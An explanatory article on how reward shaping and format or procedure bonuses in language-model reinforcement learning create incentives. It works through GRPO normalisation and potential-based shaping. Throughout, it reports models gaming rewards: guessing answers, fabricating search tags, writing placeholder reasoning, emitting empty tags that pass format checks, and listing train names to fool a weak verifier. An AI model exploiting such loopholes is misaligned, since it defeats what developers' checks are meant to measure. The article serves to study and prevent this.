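# Format and procedure bonuses in reinforcement learning: how rewards enforce a workflow and how models game them

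## How a reward can pay for the steps as well as the answer

A format or procedure bonus is extra reward that a language model gets during training for working in a required way, such as reasoning between a pair of tags or running a web search before answering. It usually comes on top of the reward for a right answer. Both are used in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places this method late in training. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then tune it on example answers and human preferences, and they add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and programming.

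In each round of this training, the training software sends the model a prompt, such as a maths problem. Researchers call the model the policy because it is mathematically a rule that assigns probabilities to the next word or action. The policy writes one complete attempt, called a rollout, which runs from the prompt through any tool calls to the final answer. A checker gives the rollout a number, the reward. An optimiser then updates the model's internal weights slightly, making the words in well-rewarded rollouts more probable and the words in poorly rewarded ones less so. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), repeated this for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. The model gets no worked solutions during these rounds, so it can learn only from its own attempts.

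### Why paying for the answer alone invites shortcuts

The simplest reward is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if not. It is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it carries no information about the steps, so a careful derivation and a lucky guess both earn 1. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists this sparseness among the main limits of outcome rewards.

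In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried to count how often models guess. They use the term "solution hacking" for a solution that reaches the right answer but, at an essential step, replaces the reasoning the problem is there to test with search, enumeration, guessing or recall. One of their examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, got about 200,162, and tried nearby odd numbers until it found a run of primes that fitted. Many people would call that a sensible method, and whether it counts as solution hacking depends on what the problem was meant to test. Other cases are less debatable, such as a chemistry answer in which the model recalled a plausible salt and checked it against one number without ruling out other candidates.

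Ren and colleagues flagged such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Among answers that ordinary marking counted as correct, GPT-4.1 had the largest share of hacks (44.1%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the smallest (8.2%). The flags came from LLM judges, language models that score another model's output. When tested on 300 solutions labelled by PhD-level experts, the judges missed 39% of the confirmed hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. The percentages are therefore rough, and Ren and colleagues treat them as lower bounds.

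Their explanation of the cause is a conjecture. If training rewards only a matching final answer, guessing and checking always beats giving up, and the reward doesn't distinguish an answer the model derived from one it found by searching. They are right to offer this "without claiming causality", since they studied finished models and could not isolate the effect of the reward from the rest of training. They also found that hacking fell across successive GPT and Gemini versions, which would be odd if more reinforcement learning simply meant more shortcuts.

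*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing cause and effect, with a controlled experiment on a related question. The task was to find a logical rule that explains why some toy trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". A model can cheat by listing the eastbound trains by name. The same 7-billion-parameter model was trained twice, with a different checker each time. The weak checker tested only whether the output labelled the given trains correctly. The strict checker first renamed all the trains, which leaves a real rule intact but breaks a list of names. In the run with the weak checker, the model's scores under the two checkers began to diverge around step 250, and after 500 steps the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. In the run with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. The divergence is an example of reward hacking,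 which means earning high reward in a way that defeats what the reward was meant to encourage. Only the checker differed between the runs, but the experiment covered just one logic benchmark and one model size.

### What a check can establish

Developers can respond by rewarding more than the answer. Adding reward terms to a task's own reward to guide learning is called reward shaping. A format reward is a reward or penalty based on the output's layout, such as whether each tag appears once and in the right order. A procedure bonus is a reward for completing a required step, such as searching before answering.

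Whether either one helps depends heavily on how the step is checked. Suppose a model must search the web before it answers. The simplest check takes a few lines of code and tests whether the output contains search tags with some text between them. The model can pass it by writing the tags and inventing the text. A stronger check tests whether a search took place. The training software keeps its own log of the queries that reached the search engine and bases the reward on that log.

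But a model may send a vague query, ignore the results and answer from memory. A tool call whose result affects neither the reasoning nor the answer is a decorative call, and making such calls to collect the bonus is one form of tool-call hacking. To establish that a search affected the answer, developers need a dependence test, in which they change or remove the search result, let the model continue from that point, and see whether its later output changes. This requires extra generation for each rollout tested. The test can also mislead, because an answer may stay the same when the search correctly confirmed what the model already had, and may change when a mangled result confused the model.

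How a reward is checked affects what the model learns, even when the expected reward starts out the same. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model had to judge whether a program was correct and could get a reward for giving a counterexample. One version gave the reward only when a checker confirmed the counterexample. The other had the same expected reward at the start of training but no such check. With the check, the counterexamples became valid more often during training, while without it their validity stayed at its starting level. Developers also cannot rely on the training record to reveal a bad check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that, for a fixed imperfect checker, the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting the wrong responses the checker accepts.

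### Three ways to combine the bonus with the answer

Let c be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let b be 1 if the check finds the required form or step, and 0 if not. The bonus has size λ (lambda). There are three common ways to build the total reward R:

- Added: R = c + λb. The bonus arrives whatever the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* adds its accuracy and format rewards like this, with equal weight.
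- Gate: R = b × c. The rollout must pass the check before any other reward is paid.
- Conditional bonus: R = c + λbc. The bonus is paid only when the final answer is also right.

With λ = 0.1, the same four rollouts score as follows.

| Rollout | Added | Gate | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, with the step | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Right answer, without the step | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, with the step | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
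| Wrong answer, without the step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The added bonus is the only one of the three that rewards a wrong answer. This helps a model that cannot yet solve anything, because it still gets a signal about the form. But rewarding wrong answers is also dangerous, and more so as λ grows. At λ = 1, a wrong answer with the step gets the same reward as a right answer without it.

The gate gives no reward for a right answer if the step is missing. This puts strong pressure on the model to comply, but it also denies credit to good solutions that took another route, and a model that almost never performs the step will get a reward of zero nearly every time. The conditional bonus still gives those solutions credit. However, on easy questions, a model that would have been right anyway can add a useless step to get the 0.1. None of the three formulas fixes a weak check, because b is whatever the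 check reports.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, found that keeping the bonus's weight λ small works less well than one would hope when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. The study trained models on maths with one reward for right answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). With equal weights, a small model reached a full score for length within about 100 training steps, while its correctness dipped. In a larger model, cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit on AIME, a mathematics competition. The overruns clearly increased only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

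They then gave the length reward only for right answers. Under the standard training algorithm, this change raised the larger model's accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3%, but it also raised the share of over-long answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. The conditional reward thus shifted the priority from compliance with the length limit towards correctness. Before this training, the model had scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its answers over the limit.

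### Why a small bonus may not stay small

The standard algorithm in these experiments is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the critic. The policy produces a group of rollouts for the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. Each rollout i then gets an advantage:

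Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes every token in that rollout more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. To keep updates small, the objective caps the gain from changing a token's probability in a single update and penalizes drift from a reference model.

If the four rollouts in the table form one group, the added bonus gives them advantages of +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09, from top to bottom. The answer counts about ten times as much as the step, as a developer who chose 0.1 presumably intended. The gate gives the first rollout +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so training discourages a right answer without the step exactly as much as a wrong answer. The conditional bonus gives +1.09, +0.90, −1.00 and −1.00.

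Now take a hard prompt. The policy produces eight rollouts and all of them are wrong, but four have the required layout and earn an added bonus of 0.1. The mean reward is 0.05. Every reward lies 0.05 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.05 too, and after the division the advantages are +1 and −1. With a bonus of 1.0, the mean and the standard deviation would both be 0.5, and the advantages would again be +1 and −1. The size of the bonus has dropped out of the calculation. (Some software computes the standard deviation with seven in the denominator instead of eight. The advantages are then ±0.935, again for either bonus.)

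Groups in which every rollout gets the same mark are common. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that when the reward is simply right or wrong, the size of GRPO's update on a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's marks. The update is therefore largest when the group is evenly split and zero when it is unanimous. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 maths problems, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight rollouts are unanimous. If a model solves a given problem one time in twenty, all eight rollouts will fail about 66% of the time. Without a bonus, these groups produce no update. With a layout bonus, their rewards can differ only because of layout, and a four-four split in layout gets the same multiplier as a four-four split between right and wrong answers.

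A bonus paid only for correct answers prevents this in groups where every answer is wrong, but not in groups where every answer is right. If eight rollouts all succeed and four include the step, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. Easy prompts can therefore teach the model to include a useless step as strongly as other prompts teach it to answer correctly.

One remedy is to leave out the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The eight rollouts then get ±0.05 with the small bonus and ±0.5 with the large one. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried this on a tool-calling task in which the format reward ran from 0 to 1 and the correctness reward from −3 to 3. The 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned the format, which appeared in 0% of its test outputs, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. The magnification that makes a small bonus risky may therefore also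 help the model learn the format. Their own method normalises each reward separately and then applies the weights. In the eight-rollout case, this would preserve the 0.1 at that stage, provided the developer enters it as a weight instead of building it into the reward.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *REINFORCE++* that advantages explode when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. "Explode" is a bit strong, because no advantage in a group of eight can exceed about 2.65, but advantages can still be enormously out of proportion to the differences in reward. Their basic method subtracts the mean of the whole training batch, typically 1,024 rollouts or more, and divides by the batch's standard deviation instead of the group's. A variant for reasoning tasks subtracts the group's mean first and then divides by the batch's standard deviation.

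If the eight wrong rollouts are in a batch of 1,024 where every other group splits evenly between right and wrong and earns no bonus, the batch's standard deviation is close to 0.5. Under the reasoning variant, the advantages are then about ±0.1 for a bonus of 0.1 and about ±1 for a bonus of 1.0, so the size the developer chose for the bonus still matters. Under the basic method, the small bonus gives advantages of about −0.8 with the layout and −1.0 without it, so training discourages all eight rollouts. Hu and colleagues report that the reasoning variant had better average accuracy than GRPO on tool-using maths problems, 24.1% against 22.6%, though that comparison didn't test format bonuses. The reasoning variant's advantages also depend on the rest of the batch. If nearly every group is all wrong, as can happen early in training on hard problems, the batch's standard deviation shrinks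 to the scale of the bonus, and the advantages return to roughly +1 and −1.

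## Shaping rewards in early reinforcement learning

GRPO's normalisation affects how strongly a bonus acts on each update. But a bonus can also change which behaviour earns the most reward, whatever the training algorithm. Researchers encountered this problem in the 1990s, and in 1999 three of them proved which kind of bonus a developer can add to any task without changing the best way to do it.

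This older work calls the learner an agent and one attempt at the task an episode. At each step the agent is in some state, such as the position and tilt of a bicycle. It takes an action, moves to a new state and gets a reward. The total reward over the episode is called the return. A language model fits the same description if the state is all the text so far, including any search results.

### The bicycle, the soccer robot and the robot arm

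Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that can barely stay upright will almost never reach a distant goal by chance, so in their first experiments they added a reward for driving towards the goal, with no penalty for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function had caused this behaviour.

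The slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with a small example. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions with the goal at the far end. Every move gives a reward of −1, except the last move into the goal, which gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal raises the reward for a forward move to 2, while a move back still gives −1. Going forward and back again therefore gives a total of 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. Subtracting 3 for each move back fixes the problem. A round trip then gives −2, as it did before the bonus, so repeating it no longer increases the agent's total reward.

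Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar failure in robot soccer. The designers gave the agent extra reward for getting to the ball, which was sensible enough, since a player needs the ball to score. The agent learned to stay next to the ball and "vibrate", touching it repeatedly without ever trying to score. Each touch earned the same reward, while a shot would have sent the ball away. Klassen's fix applies directly here. If the agent receives a reward for gaining the ball and an equal penalty for losing it, vibrating earns no net reward.

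The same kind of problem still appeared two decades later, with neural networks and a much harder task. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) tried to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the agent learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. They therefore divided the task into stages and gave a reward of 0.125 for having the fingers around the brick, 0.25 for holding it at least 3 cm above the table, and 1.0 for stacking it. The arm collects these rewards at every time step for as long as it stays in the rewarded state, and an episode has 150 steps.

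While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues saw several failures. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it flipped the brick over, and the program counted this as a grasp. The program checked for a grasp by measuring the brick's height, because its designers assumed the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. But the program measured the height at the wrong point on the brick, so flipping the brick also passed the check.

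In the most instructive failure, the arm held the brick but didn't stack it. To stack it, the arm had to pass through a gap after the grasping reward stopped and before the stacking reward began. Suppose the arm has the brick in the air by step 50. If it holds on, it earns 0.25 for each of the remaining 100 steps, or 25 in total. A finished stack would earn up to four times as much, but an agent that has never completed one has no experience of that larger reward. If it drops the brick in the attempt and doesn't recover it, it loses most of the 25. Training can therefore easily get stuck on holding the brick, even though that isn't the best policy with these values.

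Popov and colleagues found two fixes that worked. The first filled the gaps with rewards that rise smoothly, up to 0.125 as the fingers approach the brick and from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carries it towards the other brick. With rewards for reaching and grasping alone, learning had stalled at the grasp, but with the smooth rewards the agent learned the whole task. The second fix used no shaping and rewarded only the finished stack, but started each training episode at a random point along a successful attempt, so the agent was often already close to finishing. All the agents trained this way learned the task within a million time steps, which would take 16 robots less than an hour. This method avoids the risk of a badly designed bonus, but it needs a person or a previously trained controller that can already do the task.

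### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, traced well-known shaping "bugs" to a common cause and gave a general form of the repair. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is high for states that look promising. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it gets an extra reward of

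F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When γ = 1, there is no discounting and F is the change in potential. The four positions in Klassen's example have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, so F is 3 for each move forward and −3 for each move back.

Over a path of three steps with no discounting, the extra rewards add up to

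[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every state in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. A path that ends where it began adds up to zero, which is why circling stops paying. The cancellation also works with discounting, and this is the reason for the γ in the formula. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁). The second step contributes −Φ(s₁), but its reward arrives one step later and so counts γ times as much. For a path of N steps, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the result as

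shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot affect Φ(s₀), because it hasn't acted yet. If the final potential is zero, shaping lowers the return of every path from a given start by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the best path remains the best. Ng and colleagues call this policy invariance, which means that the optimal policies (those with the highest expected return) are the same with and without the extra reward.

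The formal proof also covers tasks in which chance affects what happens next. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. By definition it satisfies the Bellman equation, where r is the reward for the step and E is the average over what might happen:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Klassen subtracts Φ(s) from both sides and then, inside the brackets, adds γΦ(s′) and takes it away again:

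Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F, so Q − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task and therefore gives the optimal values there. Shaping subtracts the same number, Φ(s), from the value of every action in a given state, so the order of the actions does not change. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for any policy. A policy slightly worse than the best one is therefore worse by the same margin after shaping.

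The bonus changes none of these comparisons, but it helps by giving the agent information earlier in the episode. If the designer could set each state's potential to the best return obtainable from that state, a good action would have a shaped value of zero and a bad one a negative value, so the agent could tell them apart much sooner. In practice the designer has to estimate this return. Ng and colleagues tested one such estimate on a grid where each move earned a reward of -1 and went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, roughly the expected total reward on the way there. In another task, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. They report that such potentials can reduce learning time substantially.

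Many algorithms keep a running estimate of each Q(s, a) and correct it as rewards come in. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial estimates already include the potential. The bonus is therefore equivalent to an initial guess. That guess can speed up or slow down learning, depending on how good it is, but later experience corrects its errors.

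With this form, Popov's arm would also have lost less reward by letting go of the brick. If holding the brick is a state with a potential of 0.25, the arm earns 0.25 once, when it lifts the brick, and loses it when it drops the brick or when the episode ends. Without discounting, an arm that tries to stack the brick and fails gets the same total reward as an arm that holds on until time runs out.

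*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse to the theorem. If the designer knows nothing more about the task, any other change to the reward may make a worse policy optimal, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number. A bonus of another form can still be harmless in a particular task, but it can't be guaranteed harmless in every task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by working out, for each task, the full set of changes that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

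### Why the potential must be zero at the end

Grześ shows how the guarantee can fail if the designer ignores the last state. Suppose an agent can move from its current state to either of two endings, A with no reward or B with a reward of 100. The designer has given A a potential of 1,000, B a potential of 10, and the current state a potential of 0. With no discounting, the agent gets 1,000 for going to A and 110 for going to B, so the optimal policy now chooses the worse ending. The same happens for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

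The term responsible is γᴺΦ(s_N) in the formula for the shaped return, which depends on where the episode ends and therefore on what the agent did. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends. Both endings then add nothing, and B wins by 100 to 0. In his doctoral thesis, he had proposed a weaker rule that set the shaping reward to zero on the final move. That doesn't work, because the states just before the endings could have misleading potentials, and the agent would already have collected the difference.

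Klassen's bicycle breaks this rule, since the goal there has a potential of 9. This does no harm because every episode ends at the same goal, so the leftover amount is the same whatever the agent does. Language models don't have this safeguard, because each different finished text is a different ending. As Grześ points out, the rule also covers episodes that run out of time, so a rollout that reaches its token limit must also end with a potential of zero.

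### A search-then-answer example

Suppose a model has a 0.8 chance of answering a certain kind of question correctly from memory. If it searches the web first, the chance falls to 0.7, perhaps because the results often include a misleading page. With the outcome reward alone and no discounting, the best policy is to answer directly.

Adding a flat bonus of 0.5 for searching, the amount that R1-Searcher, a later method for training models to search, gave for using the tool, raises the expected reward of searching to 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, against 0.8 for answering directly. Searching is now the best policy, and a model that learns it will be wrong 30% of the time instead of 20%.

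A potential-based bonus of the same size assigns a potential of 0.5 to the state after a search, and 0 to the starting state and every finished answer. The search earns 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The answer that follows earns its outcome reward plus 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The expected total is 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.7, and direct answering is still better. If the developer forgets to reset the potential and a finished answer that followed a search keeps its 0.5, nothing cancels the bonus and the expected total is 1.2, the same as with the flat bonus.

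The table adds the gate and the conditional bonus, with the same bonus size of 0.5 where one applies.

| Reward | Answer directly | Search, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Flat (added) bonus | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Conditional bonus | 0.8 | 1.05 |
| Gate | 0 | 0.7 |
| Potential-based, zero at the end | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Potential-based, not reset at the end | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Giving the bonus only for right answers makes the reversal smaller but doesn't prevent it. With these probabilities, a flat bonus reverses the preference once it exceeds 0.1, and a conditional bonus once it exceeds about 0.14. A flat bonus of 0.05 would still leave direct answering with the higher expected reward, even though the bonus isn't potential-based. The converse allows harmless exceptions like this one, but the developer has to know roughly how the two success rates compare to rely on them.

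All of this assumes that the model gets the bonus only once. If it gets the bonus for every search, it can collect reward by searching repeatedly, as the soccer robot did by touching the ball. A rollout with k searches then has an expected reward of 0.7 + 0.5k, provided that further searches don't change the accuracy. That is 1.7 for two searches and 5.7 for ten. Even a model that searches twice and then always answers wrongly gets 1.0, more than the 0.8 it can expect from answering directly.

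A smaller bonus only raises the number of searches needed. At 0.01 per search, eleven searches bring the expected reward to 0.81. The reward has no upper limit, so the model stops only when it reaches a limit on tool calls or text length. Making the bonus conditional on a right answer helps if the extra searches reduce accuracy, but if accuracy stays at 0.7, the model still gains from each extra search. The Brown University slides describe the same problem for a bicycle rewarded for balancing. The balancing rewards can add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal, particularly if turning towards the goal risks a fall, and adjusting their relative size is tricky in practice.

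A cap that rewards only the first search removes the incentive to repeat it, but the incentive to search rather than answer directly remains. A potential of 0.5 for each search made so far would remove both incentives, because a model that had searched ten times would lose the 5 it had gained when it answered.

### Bonuses that are meant to change the best policy

Whether the theorem is useful depends on the purpose of the bonus. If a developer only wants a model to learn faster, the bonus should not change which policy is optimal under the outcome reward, and the potential-based form guarantees that it won't. But a developer may want the model to search even when it would score higher by answering from memory, because readers can check an answer that comes with a source and facts may have changed since the training data were collected. This requires a bonus that changes which policy is optimal.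 A potential-based bonus can't do that, so the developer must use another kind and give up the guarantee.

The simplest form of GRPO, which uses one total reward per rollout, gives developers another reason they can't just switch to the safe, potential-based form. Without discounting, a potential-based bonus adds up to −Φ(s₀) over a whole rollout. This sum is the same for every rollout in the group, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average, and training proceeds exactly as if there were no bonus. The head start that Wiewiora describes exists only in algorithms that estimate the value of individual states or actions, and GRPO has no critic to do this. Later methods that reward the change between steps still need a rule for which part of the text gets the credit.

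A developer who gives a flat bonus for a procedure therefore sets, intentionally or not, how much accuracy a model can lose by following it and still earn more reward. In the search example, a one-time bonus of λ makes searching the better policy whenever it lowers the chance of a right answer by less than λ. On questions where searching improves accuracy, the bonus doesn't change which policy is better, because the outcome reward already favours searching. But at λ = 0.5, a model that would be right 80% of the time from memory earns more by searching even if that cuts its accuracy to 31%.

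## Format rewards for reasoning tags

A flat bonus does little harm when the required step doesn't interfere with getting the right answer. Putting reasoning between tags usually doesn't, since a model can do it with almost no loss of accuracy. DeepSeek gave a bonus for it when training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 reasoning model, and other groups built on the design.

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero reward

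DeepSeek's prompt told the model to reason first and then answer, with the reasoning inside a pair of think tags and the answer inside a pair of answer tags. A program then computed

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

with equal weight on the two terms. For maths, the program compared the final answer with the reference, and the model had to put that answer in a specified place, such as a box. For programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. The format reward paid for enclosing the reasoning in think tags, so that people could read and analyse it separately from the answer. DeepSeek rewarded nothing about the content of the reasoning, because it wanted to see what the model would develop without guidance. The introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* describes the reward as based solely on correctness, which leaves out the format term. During training, the model's accuracy on the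 AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The model can earn both the format reward and the correctness reward, so weighting them equally matters less than it seems to. The format reward stops affecting training once the model has learned the format, because every rollout in a GRPO group then gets the same extra amount.

DeepSeek chose fixed rules over a learned reward model, a neural network trained to score outputs, because it had seen models hack such networks during large-scale training. Retraining the network would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. For R1 itself, DeepSeek did use learned reward models on general tasks such as writing, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. It found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

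R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

On an English task, a chain of reasoning with 900 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.9. DeepSeek reports that this reward slightly lowered performance, but it accepted the loss because people prefer readable reasoning. The formula ignores length, so a chain of reasoning consisting of one English word would earn the full 1. The incentive to write more has to come from the accuracy reward.

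In *Logic-RL*, by contrast, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) concluded that language mixing hinders reasoning and called for a penalty, because responses containing words from other languages generally had lower answer scores in their experiments. But this correlation could also arise if the model mixed languages more often on harder problems. DeepSeek's comparison changed the reward itself, so it is better evidence of a penalty's effect, although the model and tasks were different.

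### Logic-RL and its list of hacks

*Logic-RL* is more useful on how a format reward goes wrong, because it lists the ways the model cheated. The researchers trained Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on fewer than 5,000 "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would then be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. A program generates the puzzles with a single solution each, so the answers are easy to check.

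The format score is 1 if the layout is correct and −1 if not. The answer score is

- 2 if the answer fully matches the solution
- −1.5 if the program can read the answer but it contains a mistake
- −2 if the answer is missing or unreadable.

The program compares the answer with the solution only if the layout passes, so a response that fails the format check can't earn the 2 points for a correct answer. The total score is 3 for a correct answer in the right layout, −0.5 for a wrong one, and at most −1 for a response without a readable answer.

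Under these values, a model that can't yet solve the puzzles scores better by guessing in the right format than by giving up, though solving them earns far more. The training puzzles had three to seven people. With three people there are eight possible answers, so a blind guess in the right format averages about −0.06. With seven people there are 128, and the average falls to about −0.47. Both are well above the −1 for giving up.

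Under their early rules, Xie and colleagues repeatedly saw the model:

- skip the thinking and answer directly
- put its reasoning inside the answer tags
- guess repeatedly without proper reasoning
- add irrelevant nonsense to the answer
- give the right answer in a form the program couldn't extract
- return to thinking after it had already given an answer
- repeat the question, or write a phrase such as "thinking process here", in place of reasoning.

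The unextractable answer looks more like a mistake than a hack, since it earns no reward. The placeholder is the clearest case of reward hacking. The system prompt's example layout had the words "reasoning process here" between the think tags, so a model could fill the space by copying the example almost word for word.

Xie and colleagues then tightened the rules. Each tag had to appear exactly once, which ruled out a second answer block or a second round of thinking. The tags had to come in the right order, so the model couldn't answer first and add the reasoning afterwards. The conclusion had to be in a form the program could extract, which made it harder for the model to ramble inside the answer tags.

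They also recommended ending the prompt with an opening think tag. A language model continues the text it receives, so its output then starts inside the thinking block. This made the layout much easier to produce for a base model, which hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. The model can still skip the thinking by writing the closing tag immediately. A program that checks only the model's output won't find the opening tag, so the developer has to add it back before checking.

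### Whether a rule can recognise reasoning

After these repairs, Xie and colleagues called their reward system "nearly unhackable". One of their requirements is that the thinking process contain "genuine reasoning", which is much harder to write a rule for than the order of four tags.

A minimum length would catch an empty block but not a padded one. A list of banned phrases would catch "thinking process here" until the model found another filler. The program could measure how much of the block repeats the question, but it might miss a paraphrase. It could also reward words that tend to accompany careful work, but that signal would be fragile. In *Logic-RL*, responses containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" had higher answer scores than those without, while responses containing "recheck", or "reevaluate" without the hyphen, had lower ones. A bonus for the favourable words would mostly teach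 the model to use them.

For logic puzzles, the developer could apply a stricter check by requiring every inference in a formal notation and having a program verify each one. This would reject filler, but it would also reject sound reasoning in ordinary English, and few tasks outside logic and mathematics allow it. An LLM judge could read ordinary English, but it is a learned scorer, which DeepSeek had avoided using. Establishing that the answer came from the reasoning requires a dependence test, because a model could pass any of these checks by settling on an answer first and writing a valid derivation afterwards.

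The trained model's results still suggest that it did more than put filler between the tags. Its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89%. On eight-person puzzles, which it had not trained on, accuracy rose from 1% to 67%, while a blind guess would be right once in 256 tries. Its responses grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens over the first 1,000 steps.

If the reward is nearly unhackable, as claimed, that is probably in large part because of the puzzles. Guessing almost never solves them and the model can't simply recall the solutions, so the answer score already rewards reasoning, and exploiting a loophole in the format check would gain the model little. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so the same format rules would do much less to prevent hacking.

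### What the Open-R1 functions accept

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATQuest*, adapted two format rewards from Open-R1, a Hugging Face code library, and printed the code, so readers can work out exactly what each reward accepts. They used the rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic problems that required finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. A right answer earned 1, and each format reward had a weight of 0.05.

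The first function gives 0.25 for each of the four tags (opening and closing think, opening and closing answer) that appears exactly once. The second looks for a pair of think tags around any text, followed by a pair of answer tags around any text, with at most one space or line break between the two pairs. It divides the length of the matching passage by the length of the whole output, so text outside the tags lowers the score.

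An output that consists of only the four tags in the right order, with no reasoning or answer between them, gets full marks on both scores. Each tag appears once, so the tag count is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The pattern also matches, because "any text" can be empty. The match covers all 32 characters of the output, so the second score is 32/32 = 1.

The same rules give these scores to some other outputs:

| Output | Tag count | Pattern match |
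|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer, each in its tags | 1 | 1 |
| All four tags, nothing between them | 1 | 1 |
| Answer block before the think block | 1 | 0 |
| Correct layout with a blank line between the blocks | 1 | 0 |
| Correct layout after an introduction that takes up a tenth of the text | 1 | 0.9 |
| Correct layout, but the opening think tag is in the prompt | 0.75 | 0 |

The blank line fails because it is two line breaks and the pattern allows only one. A careful solution can therefore lose the whole pattern score over a harmless blank line, while a response with empty tags still receives it.

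With the weights Zhao and colleagues chose, the empty output earns 0.1 in total, the same as a long attempt that ends in a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1.1 whether the think block is empty or contains full reasoning. The two format rewards therefore give the model no incentive to reason. That incentive has to come from the 1 point for a right answer, and apparently it did. On problems in mathematical notation, the model's responses grew quickly at first, became shorter for a while as they ran into the length limit, and then levelled off. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the same kind of problem, its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 70.8%.

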